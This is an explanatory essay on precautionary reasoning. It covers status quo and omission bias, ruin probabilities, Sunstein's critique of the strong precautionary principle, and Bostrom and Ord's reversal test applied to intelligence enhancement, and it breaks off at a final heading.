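# Status quo bias, omission bias and the reversal test in precautionary reasoning

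## What precaution, ruin and doing nothing mean

People who make precautionary arguments want to stop, delay or restrict an activity because it might cause serious harm, even though nobody has proved that it will. Regulators meet such arguments over medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and lately over artificial intelligence. Most of these arguments rest on the assumption that not going ahead is the safe choice. That is sometimes true, but "not going ahead" can mean several different things, some of them dangerous.

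Drug licensing is a simple example of the difficulty. Suppose a company applies to sell a new heart drug. Trials suggest that it would save about 300 patients a year who now die, and that a rare side effect might kill 20 others (the figures are invented). The regulator can license the drug now or ask for three more years of trials. If she licenses it and the side effect is real, 20 people a year will die from a drug she approved, and their families will know why. If she waits, about 900 people will die over the three years from a disease they already had, and few of their relatives will ever learn that a treatment existed. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, treats this delay, known as "drug lag", as the most familiar case of caution that causes deaths. He asks whether the precautionary course is to require extensive testing before sale or to do the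 opposite.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle turns "better safe than sorry" into a rule for public decisions. It has no agreed wording; Sunstein reports variations in at least fourteen international documents. Most versions combine a possible harm, uncertainty about that harm and a measure against it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. They differ in how grave the harm must be, how much evidence they require, and what one should then do.

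The standard weak form comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A regulator who accepts this may restrict the heart drug before anyone has established whether the side effect is real, but she is not obliged to. Sunstein accepts the weak form. He calls it a truism, though a useful one against people who demand proof of harm before spending anything to prevent it.

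In 1998 some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and endorsed the strong form. They declared that precautionary measures should be taken whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even without an established causal link, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. Under this rule a drug stays off the market until the company shows that it is safe. The group also said that decision makers should examine every alternative, including "no action".

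Critics and defenders of the strong form do not always have the same rule in mind. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends it as a shift in the burden of proof on safety. Sunstein attacks a harsher rule, a presumption in favour of stringent regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. How much the two rules differ depends on what the company would have to show, as Sunstein concedes about burdens of proof in general. He also borrows a list of four versions from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The weakest is that "uncertainty should not preclude regulation", the middle two call for safety margins and the best available technology, and the strongest prohibits anything whose proponents cannot show that it poses no appreciable risk.

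### Ruin and repeated risk

The most serious argument for a strong form of the precautionary principle concerns ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as death for a person or extinction for humanity. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) start from a gambler who has lost his whole fortune and cannot keep playing. They call such a point an absorbing barrier, meaning that a process ends when it reaches that point, however good its prospects were.

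The mathematics is short. Let each exposure to a risk carry a probability *p* of ruin, and let the exposures be independent of one another. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*. The chance of surviving *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of ruin somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A seemingly tolerable 1% annual risk of ruin becomes a risk of about 63% over a century, because the chance of surviving all hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At the risk of one in ten thousand that Taleb and colleagues mention, ruin becomes more likely than survival after roughly 6,900 exposures. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical 2% risk of human extinction from each release of a new AI model. By the same formula, extinction becomes more likely than not with the thirty-fifth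 release.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They point out that someone who accepts one such risk as a reasonable one-off has no grounds for refusing the next. This is right for risks that recur at full strength, but not all risks do. If the chance of ruin is 1% in the first year and halves every year after, the total chance over all future time is only about 2%. So we have to check in each case whether *p* falls over time and whether the exposures continue.

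The formula also applies to background risk, the danger that continues if the new activity does not go ahead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the example of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. He might die during the operation. Without it, his risk of dying on any given day is small, but the risk accumulates, and he can expect to live only several more months.

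### Why averages mislead

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This works well enough for losses that people can recover, as when an insurer loses money on one policy and earns it back on others. It is a poor guide to what will happen to someone who suffers losses one after another.

A gambler bets on a coin toss that multiplies his wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average of the two is 1.05, so his expected gain is 5% a round. But one head and one tail together leave him with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he had, a loss of about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, the average wealth across all possible outcomes is more than 130 times the starting stake, but a gambler with fifty heads and fifty tails has about half of one per cent of his stake left. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money. *The time interpretation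 of expected utility theory* (2018), which analyses a gamble with these growth rates, attributes the 5% gain to an imaginary crowd of gamblers playing side by side, to which no actual gambler has access. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) defines a quantity as *ergodic* if its average over all possible states equals its average over time. The gambler's wealth is not ergodic.

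This gambler never quite reaches zero, but a player can lose everything in a bet that the economist Tyler Cowen put to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox* reproduces the exchange. The player has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that anything remains is roughly 1 in 840. The whole average comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 Earths.

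The arithmetic shows that the average shouldn't be read as a forecast. The average can rise even when ruin is nearly certain, and after ruin there are no later rounds in which to win anything back. This doesn't prove that maximising the average is wrong. Somebody could insist that a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths is worth more than one Earth for certain, and Bankman-Fried had just told Cowen that he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risk.

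Taleb and colleagues go further and drop cost-benefit analysis for ruin altogether. They argue that harm lasting for all future time is infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But if both options carry some chance of ruin, this argument rules out both, because each has an infinite expected harm. Choosing between them still requires asking which chance of ruin is smaller.

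Taleb and colleagues, though, apply the argument only where harm could spread through a whole system and end it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates the same idea in layers. The death of a person together with family and friends is worse than that person's death alone, and the death of the entire ecosystem is the biggest risk of all. Taleb and colleagues place genetically modified crops under strict precaution because the plants can spread beyond control. They leave out vaccines, antibiotics used on a limited scale, and small amounts of nuclear power. The heart drug falls outside the argument as well. Its harm is ruin for a patient it kills, but society survives and can withdraw the drug, so the regulator still has to weigh the deaths it may cause against the deaths it may prevent.

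### Three meanings of doing nothing

"Doing nothing" can mean three things. It can mean keeping the *existing state*, or how things are now. It can mean allowing the *default course*, which is whatever will happen if the agent does not intervene, and which may be rapid change. It can also describe the agent's own conduct, an *omission*, in which the agent does not act to alter the default course.

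The differences show up when a situation will change on its own. For example, a river will flood a village next week unless someone raises the bank, and the village council has the workers and shovels to do it.

| What the council does | Does the existing state continue (a dry village)? | Does the default course run (a flood)? | Is it an omission by the council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nobody | No | Yes | Yes |
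| Raises the bank high enough | Yes | No | No |
| Raises the bank too little, and the water comes over | No | Yes | No |

Here the council can keep things as they are only by digging. The failed bank shows the difference between what happens and what the councillors do, because they act but the flood arrives much as it would have done anyway.

The default also depends on who is choosing. Suppose a farmer has already begun to raise the bank on his own. The council's default is now that the village stays dry, because that is what will happen if the council does nothing. Ordering the farmer to stop would be an act, even if the councillors described it as leaving the river alone.

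In the drug case, the three meanings of doing nothing coincide, at least while the death rate is steady. A regulator who withholds the licence keeps the existing state, lets the default course run and omits to act, which may be why refusal feels so much like doing nothing. If the disease starts to spread, withholding the licence is still an omission, but it no longer keeps the existing state, because the number of deaths rises.

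A careful decision rule can favour acting over doing nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it might also be unnecessary, because the lake will recover by itself, or useless, because the lake will die regardless. The treatment also harms the animals that drink there. Hansson scores a dead lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Someone who wants the least bad worst case leaves the lake untreated, since the worst outcome is then −12, against −17 if the lake dies after treatment. Someone who wants to minimise the greatest possible regret treats it, since wrongly withholding the treatment would lose 7 points and wrongly giving it only 5. Both rules are cautious, and both have defenders as readings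 of the precautionary principle.

### When a preference is a bias

Many people tend to favour the existing state of affairs, or to favour omissions over actions. Calling either tendency a bias adds the claim that it is a mistake.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define *status quo bias* as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo", so a preference for the status quo is a bias only if it is inappropriate. In one well-known experiment, students were randomly given either a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate, and about 90% then declined to swap. Their choice was not necessarily irrational, because they may have grown fond of what they had been given. A regulator can't defend a preference for present arrangements in the same way, because she must judge which policy is better for other people, and her own attachment is no evidence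 about that. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to look for this error in ethical judgements by asking people who oppose a change in one direction about a change in the other.

*Omission bias* is an unjustified preference for a harmful omission over an equally or less harmful act. If the regulator knew that the figures for the heart drug were right and still preferred the 300 deaths from refusal to the 20 from approval, only because she would have caused the 20, she might have this bias. The psychologists Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, call the pattern a bias because it keeps people from achieving their own goals concerning outcomes. But someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die has a goal that is not only about outcomes, so she has made no mistake by her own standards. Bostrom and Ord allow for this when they say that omission bias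 can be found even where, presumably, no such moral constraint is involved.

The two biases are easy to confuse because in most everyday choices, and in many of the early experiments, keeping the existing state requires no action. In the river example, it requires raising the bank. A villager who is too attached to things as they are will want to raise it whatever it costs, while an official who is too afraid of causing harm will do nothing.

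The main positions differ on whether someone who holds back out of caution is making either mistake. Sunstein holds that advocates of strong precaution mistake inaction for safety, since every available step, including refusal, creates risks of its own. Häggström gives restraint extra weight. He holds that those who would expose everyone to a catastrophic risk, in his case the developers of advanced AI, must first show convincingly that the risk is small, and should not proceed without democratic consent. Bostrom denies that there is any risk-free baseline, and would have us compare complete courses of action, each with its own hazards.

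## The case that precaution mistakes inaction for safety

Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no advice at all because, if applied consistently, it forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between. In his view, people think it favours restrictions only because they overlook the harm that restrictions can do.

### Risks on every side

A restriction can cause deaths by keeping something useful from people. Drug lag is one example. Another is golden rice, a genetically modified crop that might improve diets in poor countries. A ban on modified crops would protect people there from any unknown dangers of the rice, but some of them might die without it.

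Restrictions can also push people towards substitutes. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, some of the likely replacements were carcinogens too. The agency's head later worried about strict limits on arsenic in drinking water. She said the cost of meeting such limits had forced some local water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells containing even more arsenic.

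Even a regulation that doesn't lead to a harmful substitute costs money, and poorer people tend to have worse health. Sunstein cites one estimate that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending causes a death, and another that puts the figure at $15 million. He doesn't endorse either number, and he notes that researchers dispute whether the effect exists at all. The proposed arsenic standard would have cost about $200 million and saved between 5 and 112 lives a year. By the two estimates, that spending would also cause roughly 13 to 28 deaths a year. On balance, the standard could do anything from saving about a hundred lives a year to causing more than twenty deaths.

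Sunstein (2010) argues in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* that the strong principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". As he reads it, the principle requires stringent controls on any plausible risk. Those controls create plausible risks of their own, so the principle also requires controls on the controls. Leaving the activity alone doesn't satisfy the principle either, since the activity's own risk triggered it, and a partial restriction brings some of each danger.

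Demanding better evidence before the principle applies does not repair it. The philosopher Steel, who defends the principle, explains why in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Wherever we set the threshold, the harms of a precaution will sometimes meet it too, and the principle will again recommend both for and against taking that precaution.

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to apply the rule only to companies, as Sachs does with his burden of proof. The regulator would then not have to show that refusing a drug is safe. This rule does give guidance, but its defenders have to explain why deaths from the drug count and deaths from its absence don't. One explanation is that duties not to harm are weightier than duties to help. Steel objects that a government that enacts a regulation is acting, so the harms of the regulation fall under the weightier duty too. The restricted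 rule therefore remains open to the charge that it is one-sided.

### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Many people find the strong principle useful, which is odd if it forbids everything. In *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argues that the principle works only for people who "wear blinders". He names five psychological mechanisms that determine which risks these people see, and adds that politicians and interest groups exploit those mechanisms.

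*Loss aversion* is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. People usually measure losses and gains from the existing state, so the side effects of a new technology look like losses, while the cures it would have brought look like gains that never arrived. Sunstein's example is the cloning of human cells for medical treatment. Many people who want to ban it focus on the possible harms and give much less thought to the patients who would go untreated. He calls this a form of status quo bias and connects it with people's tolerance of familiar dangers such as driving, which kills tens of thousands of Americans a year.

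People may also *believe that nature is benevolent*, so that danger comes mainly from human interference. Most people think natural chemicals are safer than man-made ones, but in one survey 85% of toxicologists rejected the claim that natural chemicals are generally less harmful. One study attributed only 25 of the 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England from ionising radiation to human sources. Sunstein concedes that this belief makes some sense, because nature often consists of systems and interfering with a system can have unintended effects, but he argues that leaving nature alone can also be deadly.

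The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade, although the danger doesn't rise and fall in the same way. Similarly, in regulation, everyone knows that arsenic is a poison, but it takes more thought to realise that strict rules on nuclear power might lead people to use a more dangerous source of energy. Availability also differs between countries. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor made Americans anxious about nuclear power, while the French, who rely on it heavily and had no comparable accident to remember, never built a strong movement against it.

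*Probability neglect* differs from availability because people hardly estimate the probability at all. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions, they attend to the bad outcome and not to its likelihood. His best evidence is an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of something unpleasant. For a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is about what one would expect. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but the median offer was only about 43% higher. Someone who feels this way about a nuclear accident will want the same precautions whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

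Finally, *system neglect* is the failure to see that a change in one part of a system will alter the others. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people manage a computer-simulated region, where they could drill wells, improve the care of cattle or immunise children. Many of them, including highly educated ones, caused disasters, for example by increasing the number of cattle without foreseeing that the herds would overgraze the land. Sunstein finds the same mistake in New York in 1993, when parents demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools. The risk to a child was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents changed their minds when they learned that the schools would stay closed for weeks.

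These mechanisms are real, but they don't all favour precaution. People who haven't seen a flood recently are less likely to insure against one. Sunstein also acknowledges that people tend to be too optimistic, and that they sometimes treat a risk as trivial because worrying about it is unpleasant. Dörner's simulation could also support caution about new technologies, which are also interventions in complicated systems. The participants who did well either foresaw the full set of effects or took small, reversible steps.

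We cannot tell from the psychology of these biases which option in a particular choice is more dangerous. Sunstein suspects that probability neglect makes people favour strong measures against global warming, but he also thinks the facts seem to justify such measures, so these people may be right for a bad reason. Finding out whether someone's preference for the existing state is itself a mistake requires something more specific, such as Bostrom and Ord's reversal test.

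### Baron's argument about harmful omissions

Sunstein's regulator overlooks the harm she does by holding back, whereas the psychologist Jonathan Baron's argument is about people who recognize that harm and hold back anyway. One example in Baron and Ritov is a debate in the early 1970s about whether to seed hurricanes by releasing particles into the clouds to weaken the storm. Some people opposed seeding even if it would reduce the total harm. They argued that a seeded hurricane would hurt different people, and that whoever decided to seed it would be responsible.

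We can't easily show that this is an error in the usual way, by catching people breaking their own rules. Many people still prefer the harmful omission after someone has pointed out what they are doing, and they defend the preference. Baron and Ritov therefore argue instead that we make decisions to achieve goals. If the goal is that fewer people die, following a rule under which more people die works against that goal, even if we endorse the rule.

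The argument assumes that our goals concern outcomes, and that a death is equally bad whether we caused it or let it happen. This is most plausible when the same person faces both dangers. The hypothetical heart drug would save 300 patients a year and kill 20. If nobody can tell in advance whom it will save and whom it will kill, each patient has a better chance of surviving with the drug on the market. A patient who simply wants to live has no reason to prefer dying of heart disease to dying of a side effect. A regulator who refuses the drug to avoid causing any deaths defeats the goals of all the people she is supposed to protect. The same reasoning applies to a parent who rejects a vaccine that is less dangerous than the disease, as many subjects in vaccination experiments did.

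The hurricane is a harder case because seeding might send the storm towards a town it would otherwise have missed, and the people there would be harmed and could object beforehand. People don't all share a single goal here, so Baron also needs the premise that we should minimise total harm, whoever suffers it. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die may reject that premise, and Baron's argument doesn't refute her. The argument still has force against public officials, because it is not clear why citizens should bear a greater risk so that an official can feel less responsible.

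### Who gets the blame in drug approval

Even an official whose only goal is to save lives has a personal reason to delay a drug. Suppose 1,000 people a year die of the heart disease and the drug would save 300 of them. If she refuses it, no doctor can examine the 1,000 dead and pick out the 300. Each family can say only that the drug had a 30% chance of saving their relative. If she approves it and it kills 20 people by causing a rare kind of liver failure, doctors can identify the victims. Their relatives can sue, and reporters can ask who signed the approval.

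The law can reinforce this preference for inaction. Baron and Ritov point out that American courts held drug companies liable for the harm caused by compulsory vaccines, even well-made ones, but not for the harm caused by failing to produce a vaccine.

Refusing the heart drug leads to fifteen times as many deaths as approving it, a difference of 280 a year. Refusing is still safer for the regulator's career if each death from refusal brings her less than a fifteenth of the blame that a death from approval would bring. She needn't have omission bias herself, because she only has to predict correctly whom other people will blame.

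The size of the asymmetry varies by drug. If the side effect were a heart attack, its victims would be as hard to identify as the victims of delay, because people with heart disease have heart attacks anyway. Patients who know that a promising drug exists can also make themselves visible, as Americans with AIDS did in the 1980s when they protested against slow approvals. So the pressure to delay should be greatest when the side effect is distinctive and the patients who would benefit have never heard of the drug. This pressure gives regulators a motive to wait too long, but showing that they do would require comparing the deaths from delay with the deaths that further testing prevented.

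### How much precaution survives

These arguments don't refute precaution in general. Sunstein accepts the weak form of the principle and the European Commission's version, which requires officials to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. He rejects the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's proposal to replace precaution with trust in the resilience of nature and society. Sunstein replies that some systems are resilient but many aren't, so a general preference for leaving new technology alone is no better than a general preference for restricting it.

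The French constitution requires "provisional and proportionate" measures when serious and irreversible environmental damage is possible but uncertain. Sunstein thinks this requirement is sensible if it means that officials should weigh the risks on both sides and look for more information, but dangerous if it means that they must keep things as they are whenever such damage is possible. He asks us to imagine that provisional measures had blocked surgery or the motor car.

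In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) also proposes a precautionary rule of his own, an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. In such cases, regulators may do best to follow *maximin*, the rule from Hansson's lake example of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. This considerable concession brings him close to some who defend precaution against him.

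The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) restricts maximin to cases in which we have no reliable probabilities, care little about what we would give up, and face a realistic threat of an outcome we could hardly accept. He gives the example of choosing between two gambles with unknown odds, one that pays $100 or gets you shot and one that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. A principle with these limits doesn't forbid the precautions it recommends, because it recommends a precaution only if we give up little that we care about by taking it. Steel agrees that this avoids the contradiction, but objects that the remaining cases are so easy that many other decision rules would give the same answer. He prefers to build on proportionality, the idea that the response should match the size of the risk. He admits that this needs more work, since a proportionate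 precaution might still have side effects bad enough to call for precautions of their own.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, also worries that Gardiner's rule is trivial, and tries to extend it to cases where the precaution is expensive. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Under maximin, we should ban it, which seems silly because the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain. If the worst case were the death of millions, a ban would look much better. We can make this rough comparison without any probabilities, provided we know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers another middle course: versions of the principle that give worst cases extra weight but not all the weight.

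Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution isn't too burdensome. He goes further when the danger is a catastrophe of unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He then considers strong protective measures reasonable, and writes that "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". He mentions pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence as possible examples. He also warns that eliminating every worst case from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health and safety. His position in 2024 is therefore far from a general case against caution, though he still insists on asking what the caution would sacrifice.

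The charge that precaution mistakes inaction for safety also fits some cases much better than others. It fits drug licensing, where a cautious regulator preserves the status quo by doing nothing. But when a dangerous product is already on the market, a cautious government has to act. Sunstein cites case studies in which governments responded too slowly to asbestos, sulphur dioxide and other hazards, and he says that scientific doubt held back public health measures against tobacco. According to a review of *Laws of Fear* in the magazine *America*, scientists from groups such as the World Health Organization agree that tobacco and alcohol are major killers, but say that this is no reason to ignore more than 60,000 American deaths a year from industrial toxins. An official who leaves such a toxin in use only because she would be responsible for any harm caused by a ban prefers a harmful omission,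 and Baron's argument then counts in favour of the ban.

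## How the reversal test works and what its critics say

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies when someone thinks that raising a certain quantity, or parameter, would have bad consequences overall. We then ask her whether lowering it would also be bad. If she thinks so, she has to "explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

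### Making everyone more intelligent

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a medically safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence, such as genetic engineering. They ask only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance, and leave open whether it might be wrong for some other reason. Nobody can calculate the answer, because the social and political effects are too hard to predict, and even someone who knew them all might struggle to judge whether they had made the world better. Judgements about enhancement therefore depend heavily on intuition, which status quo bias can distort.

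Opponents of enhancing intelligence have many reasons to expect harm. More intelligent people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons, and they might oppress anyone without the enhancement. Other critics doubt that it would bring much benefit. The bioethicist Søren Holm argued that greater intelligence would improve a person's social status only as long as most other people didn't have it too. He asked what would happen to the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge if everybody could go there.

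The reversal test applies these worries to lowering intelligence. If more intelligent people would be too good at making weapons, perhaps we should make everyone slightly less intelligent. If intelligence affects only people's rank, lowering everyone's by the same amount should do no harm. Hardly anyone accepts either conclusion. But someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence is claiming that its benefits and dangers happen to balance best at the current level, and needs a reason for thinking so.

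### Why the present value is rarely the best one

A value is a *local optimum* if a small change in either direction makes things worse. On a graph of how good the consequences are at each level of intelligence, the local optima are the peaks. Everywhere else, a small change in one direction improves things. A parameter with a wide range of possible values usually has only a few peaks, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that it is implausible, on the face of it, that the present value happens to be at one of them.

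Suppose a parameter can take any value from 0 to 100, and the consequences improve steadily up to a single peak and then worsen at the same rate. An increase of *d* units and a decrease of *d* units will both make things worse only if the present value is within *d*/2 of the peak. If the present value is equally likely to be anywhere in the range and the peak isn't near one end, the chance of that is about 1% for changes of one unit and about 20% for changes of twenty units. The test is therefore weaker against someone who rejects only large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede.

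The calculation also assumes that nothing has moved the present value towards the peak, which is often false. The standard dose of an old drug, for example, is probably close to the best one, because doctors have tried higher and lower doses and kept the one that worked. By contrast, Kahane and Savulescu (2015), in *Normal Human Variation*, argue that evolution, environment and social pressures set the natural levels of our biological traits, and that none of these processes is directed at what we value. They claim only that we could often do significantly better by choosing the levels ourselves, not that the present levels are random or useless. So we have some reason either to raise or to lower them, though we can't tell which from this argument alone.

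### Four defences of the present level

An opponent of cognitive enhancement might reply that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. A similar argument is persuasive for the size of the heart relative to the body, because natural selection would have worked against a ratio that was much too large or too small. Bostrom and Ord give several reasons for doubting that it works for intelligence. Modern life rewards reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material, none of which mattered on the savanna. Some constraints on intelligence have also eased. A larger brain uses more energy, but food is now plentiful in much of the world, and caesarean sections have made it safer to give birth to a baby with a large head. Evolution may also have missed improvements that need several mutations at once, if the intermediate stages were harmful. Finally, natural selection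 favours traits that help people leave descendants, which may once have included a capacity for cruelty, and such traits needn't make anyone's life go better.

Another defence appeals to transition costs. The United States could reasonably keep its customary units of measurement even if the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Someone making this argument can accept that another value would be better than the present one and claim only that the transition costs outweigh the benefits. If people became more intelligent, schools might have to rewrite their curricula, and parents of ordinary ability might have some trouble raising much cleverer children. Bostrom and Ord reply that these costs come once while the benefits are permanent. Schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and some bright children already have less bright parents, which is no reason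 to wish the children less talented. But they admit that nobody can add up every such cost, and that status quo bias may affect people's guesses about the total.

An opponent can also admit that more intelligence would probably be better and still reject enhancement if the possible gains are small and the possible losses very large. Bostrom and Ord answer that things may also turn out much better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to ours. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music, let alone modern technology. The example is less reassuring than it looks, because we are the survivors of a gamble that succeeded, and its benefits went to us rather than to the tribe. Their better reply is that greater intelligence might help us prevent pandemics and other threats to humanity.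 Someone who opposes enhancement because it might be ruinous then has to compare the risks it would create with the existing risks it would reduce.

The last defence depends on whose interests count. On a *person-affecting view*, a choice matters only for its effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an *impersonal view*, the interests of all possible future people count as well. Suppose parents could select embryos to have different, more intelligent children. On a person-affecting view, the good lives of those children are no reason to select them, because they would not otherwise exist. Bostrom and Ord reply that people alive now would still benefit from a younger generation better able to cure diseases and support them in old age.

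Existing people could also enhance themselves. Almost everyone agrees that it would be foolish to lower one's own intelligence by eating lead paint, so someone who sees no benefit in becoming slightly more intelligent has to explain why her present level is just right. A very large increase might turn her into a different person, which could be bad for the person she was. But growing up also changes people profoundly, and we don't think that is bad for children.

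### Height, life span and inequality

The status quo sometimes passes the reversal test. Suppose we could make everyone four inches taller. We would have to pay to replace doors, cars and clothes, and there is no obvious benefit in being taller if everyone else is taller too. Someone who opposes making people either taller or shorter can therefore give a specific reason, which is that people have built their surroundings to fit their present height.

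Someone can also pass the test by favouring a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden". He also seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he isn't defending the present level of control. Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass.

The US President's Council on Bioethics made a weaker case in its report *Beyond Therapy*. It described possible problems with much longer lives, then said that it would not want shorter lives either and did not consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject soon afterwards. If both longer and shorter lives would be worse than present ones, the council should have explained why.

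Unequal access makes the test harder to apply. Suppose only the rich could afford to become more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. Someone who says no can't oppose the enhancement on grounds of equality alone, because the damage would make society more equal. But they note that this argument fails for people of average welfare. Making such people either better or worse off increases inequality, so their present level is a local optimum for equality.

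### The poisoned water supply

The simple test is limited because an opponent can say that a change for the better isn't worth the transition costs or the risk. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a *double reversal test*, which they introduce with a story. A chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will gradually recover, and since the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than they were before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should poison the water again to prevent this.

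Suppose the average intelligence score is 100 and the poison and the therapy each change it by five points.

| | Average score if nobody intervenes | What would keep it at 100 | Bostrom and Ord's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poison arrives | Falls to 95 | Gene therapy | Intervene |
| The poison disappears | Rises to 105 | More poison, or brain surgery | Don't intervene |

The story separates two senses of "status quo", the existing state and the default course. Someone attached to the existing level of intelligence would intervene both times, while someone who preferred to let things run their course would do nothing both times. A person who accepts the therapy and later refuses the poison chooses the higher level of intelligence each time. This fits neither pattern, but it is what she would do if she thought more intelligence was better.

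The general test works the same way for someone who thinks that raising and lowering a parameter would both be bad. We ask her whether to offset a natural change in the parameter, and whether to undo that offset when the natural change is about to disappear. If she would offset the change but not undo the offset, Bostrom and Ord see a strong case, on the face of it, for making the first intervention even if the natural change never happens. In the example, people who took the gene therapy without drinking the poison would also end up at 105.

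This is meant to deal with all four defences at once. If evolution had made 100 the best level, if schools couldn't cope with cleverer pupils, or if greater intelligence had hidden dangers, those would be reasons to put the poison back. The people who would become more intelligent already exist, so their interests count on a person-affecting view. Anyone who still refuses to restore the poison, all things considered, has in effect decided that these reasons are not strong enough.

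An opponent might reply that giving the therapy to healthy people would set a precedent for further enhancement, while giving it to victims of a poison would not. Bostrom and Ord answer by imagining a series of such disasters, each followed by therapy and recovery. By the end, people are far more intelligent than today, and the opponent has to say after which disaster they should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. This demand is a little unfair, because someone can think a long series of steps goes too far without being able to name the step at which it does.

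A more serious problem with the story is that undoing the gene therapy means poisoning people or operating on their brains, and someone may recoil from that whatever she thinks about the value of intelligence. The height example doesn't have this problem. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, we might take growth hormone to prevent it and stop once the threat had passed, which is easy and harms nobody. A fairer comparison would use a pill that people had to take every day. When the poison disappeared, they could keep the average at 100 by throwing the pills away. Many people would probably go on taking them, but throwing them away doesn't seem absurd in the way that poisoning the water does. Bostrom and Ord allow that the distinction between acting and allowing may matter morally here, and claim only that the expected consequences are much the same.

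### Costs that disappear from the story

In a 2009 chapter, *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics*, Christian Weidemann grants that the double reversal test is sometimes useful. But he thinks it can confuse matters, because the main question in many real decisions about enhancement may be whether the benefits justify the transition costs.

The poison story accounts for only some of these costs. When the poison disappears, people still face the burdens of living with greater intelligence, such as rewriting school curricula, so their decision takes those into account. But they developed the therapy and gave it to everyone years earlier, to escape brain damage, and they don't have to do so again. Suppose that providing the therapy lowers welfare by 10 units, that the brain damage would lower it by 12, and that five extra points of intelligence raise it by 8 (again, the figures are invented). People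 should take the therapy when the poison arrives, and they shouldn't undo it when the poison disappears. If there had never been any poison, though, the therapy would leave them 2 units worse off.

Bostrom and Ord can fairly reply that they assumed a safe and affordable therapy, so the cost of providing it is small and their conclusion may well hold in their example. For a real proposal, someone still has to compare the cost with the expected benefit.

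### What the objector has to show

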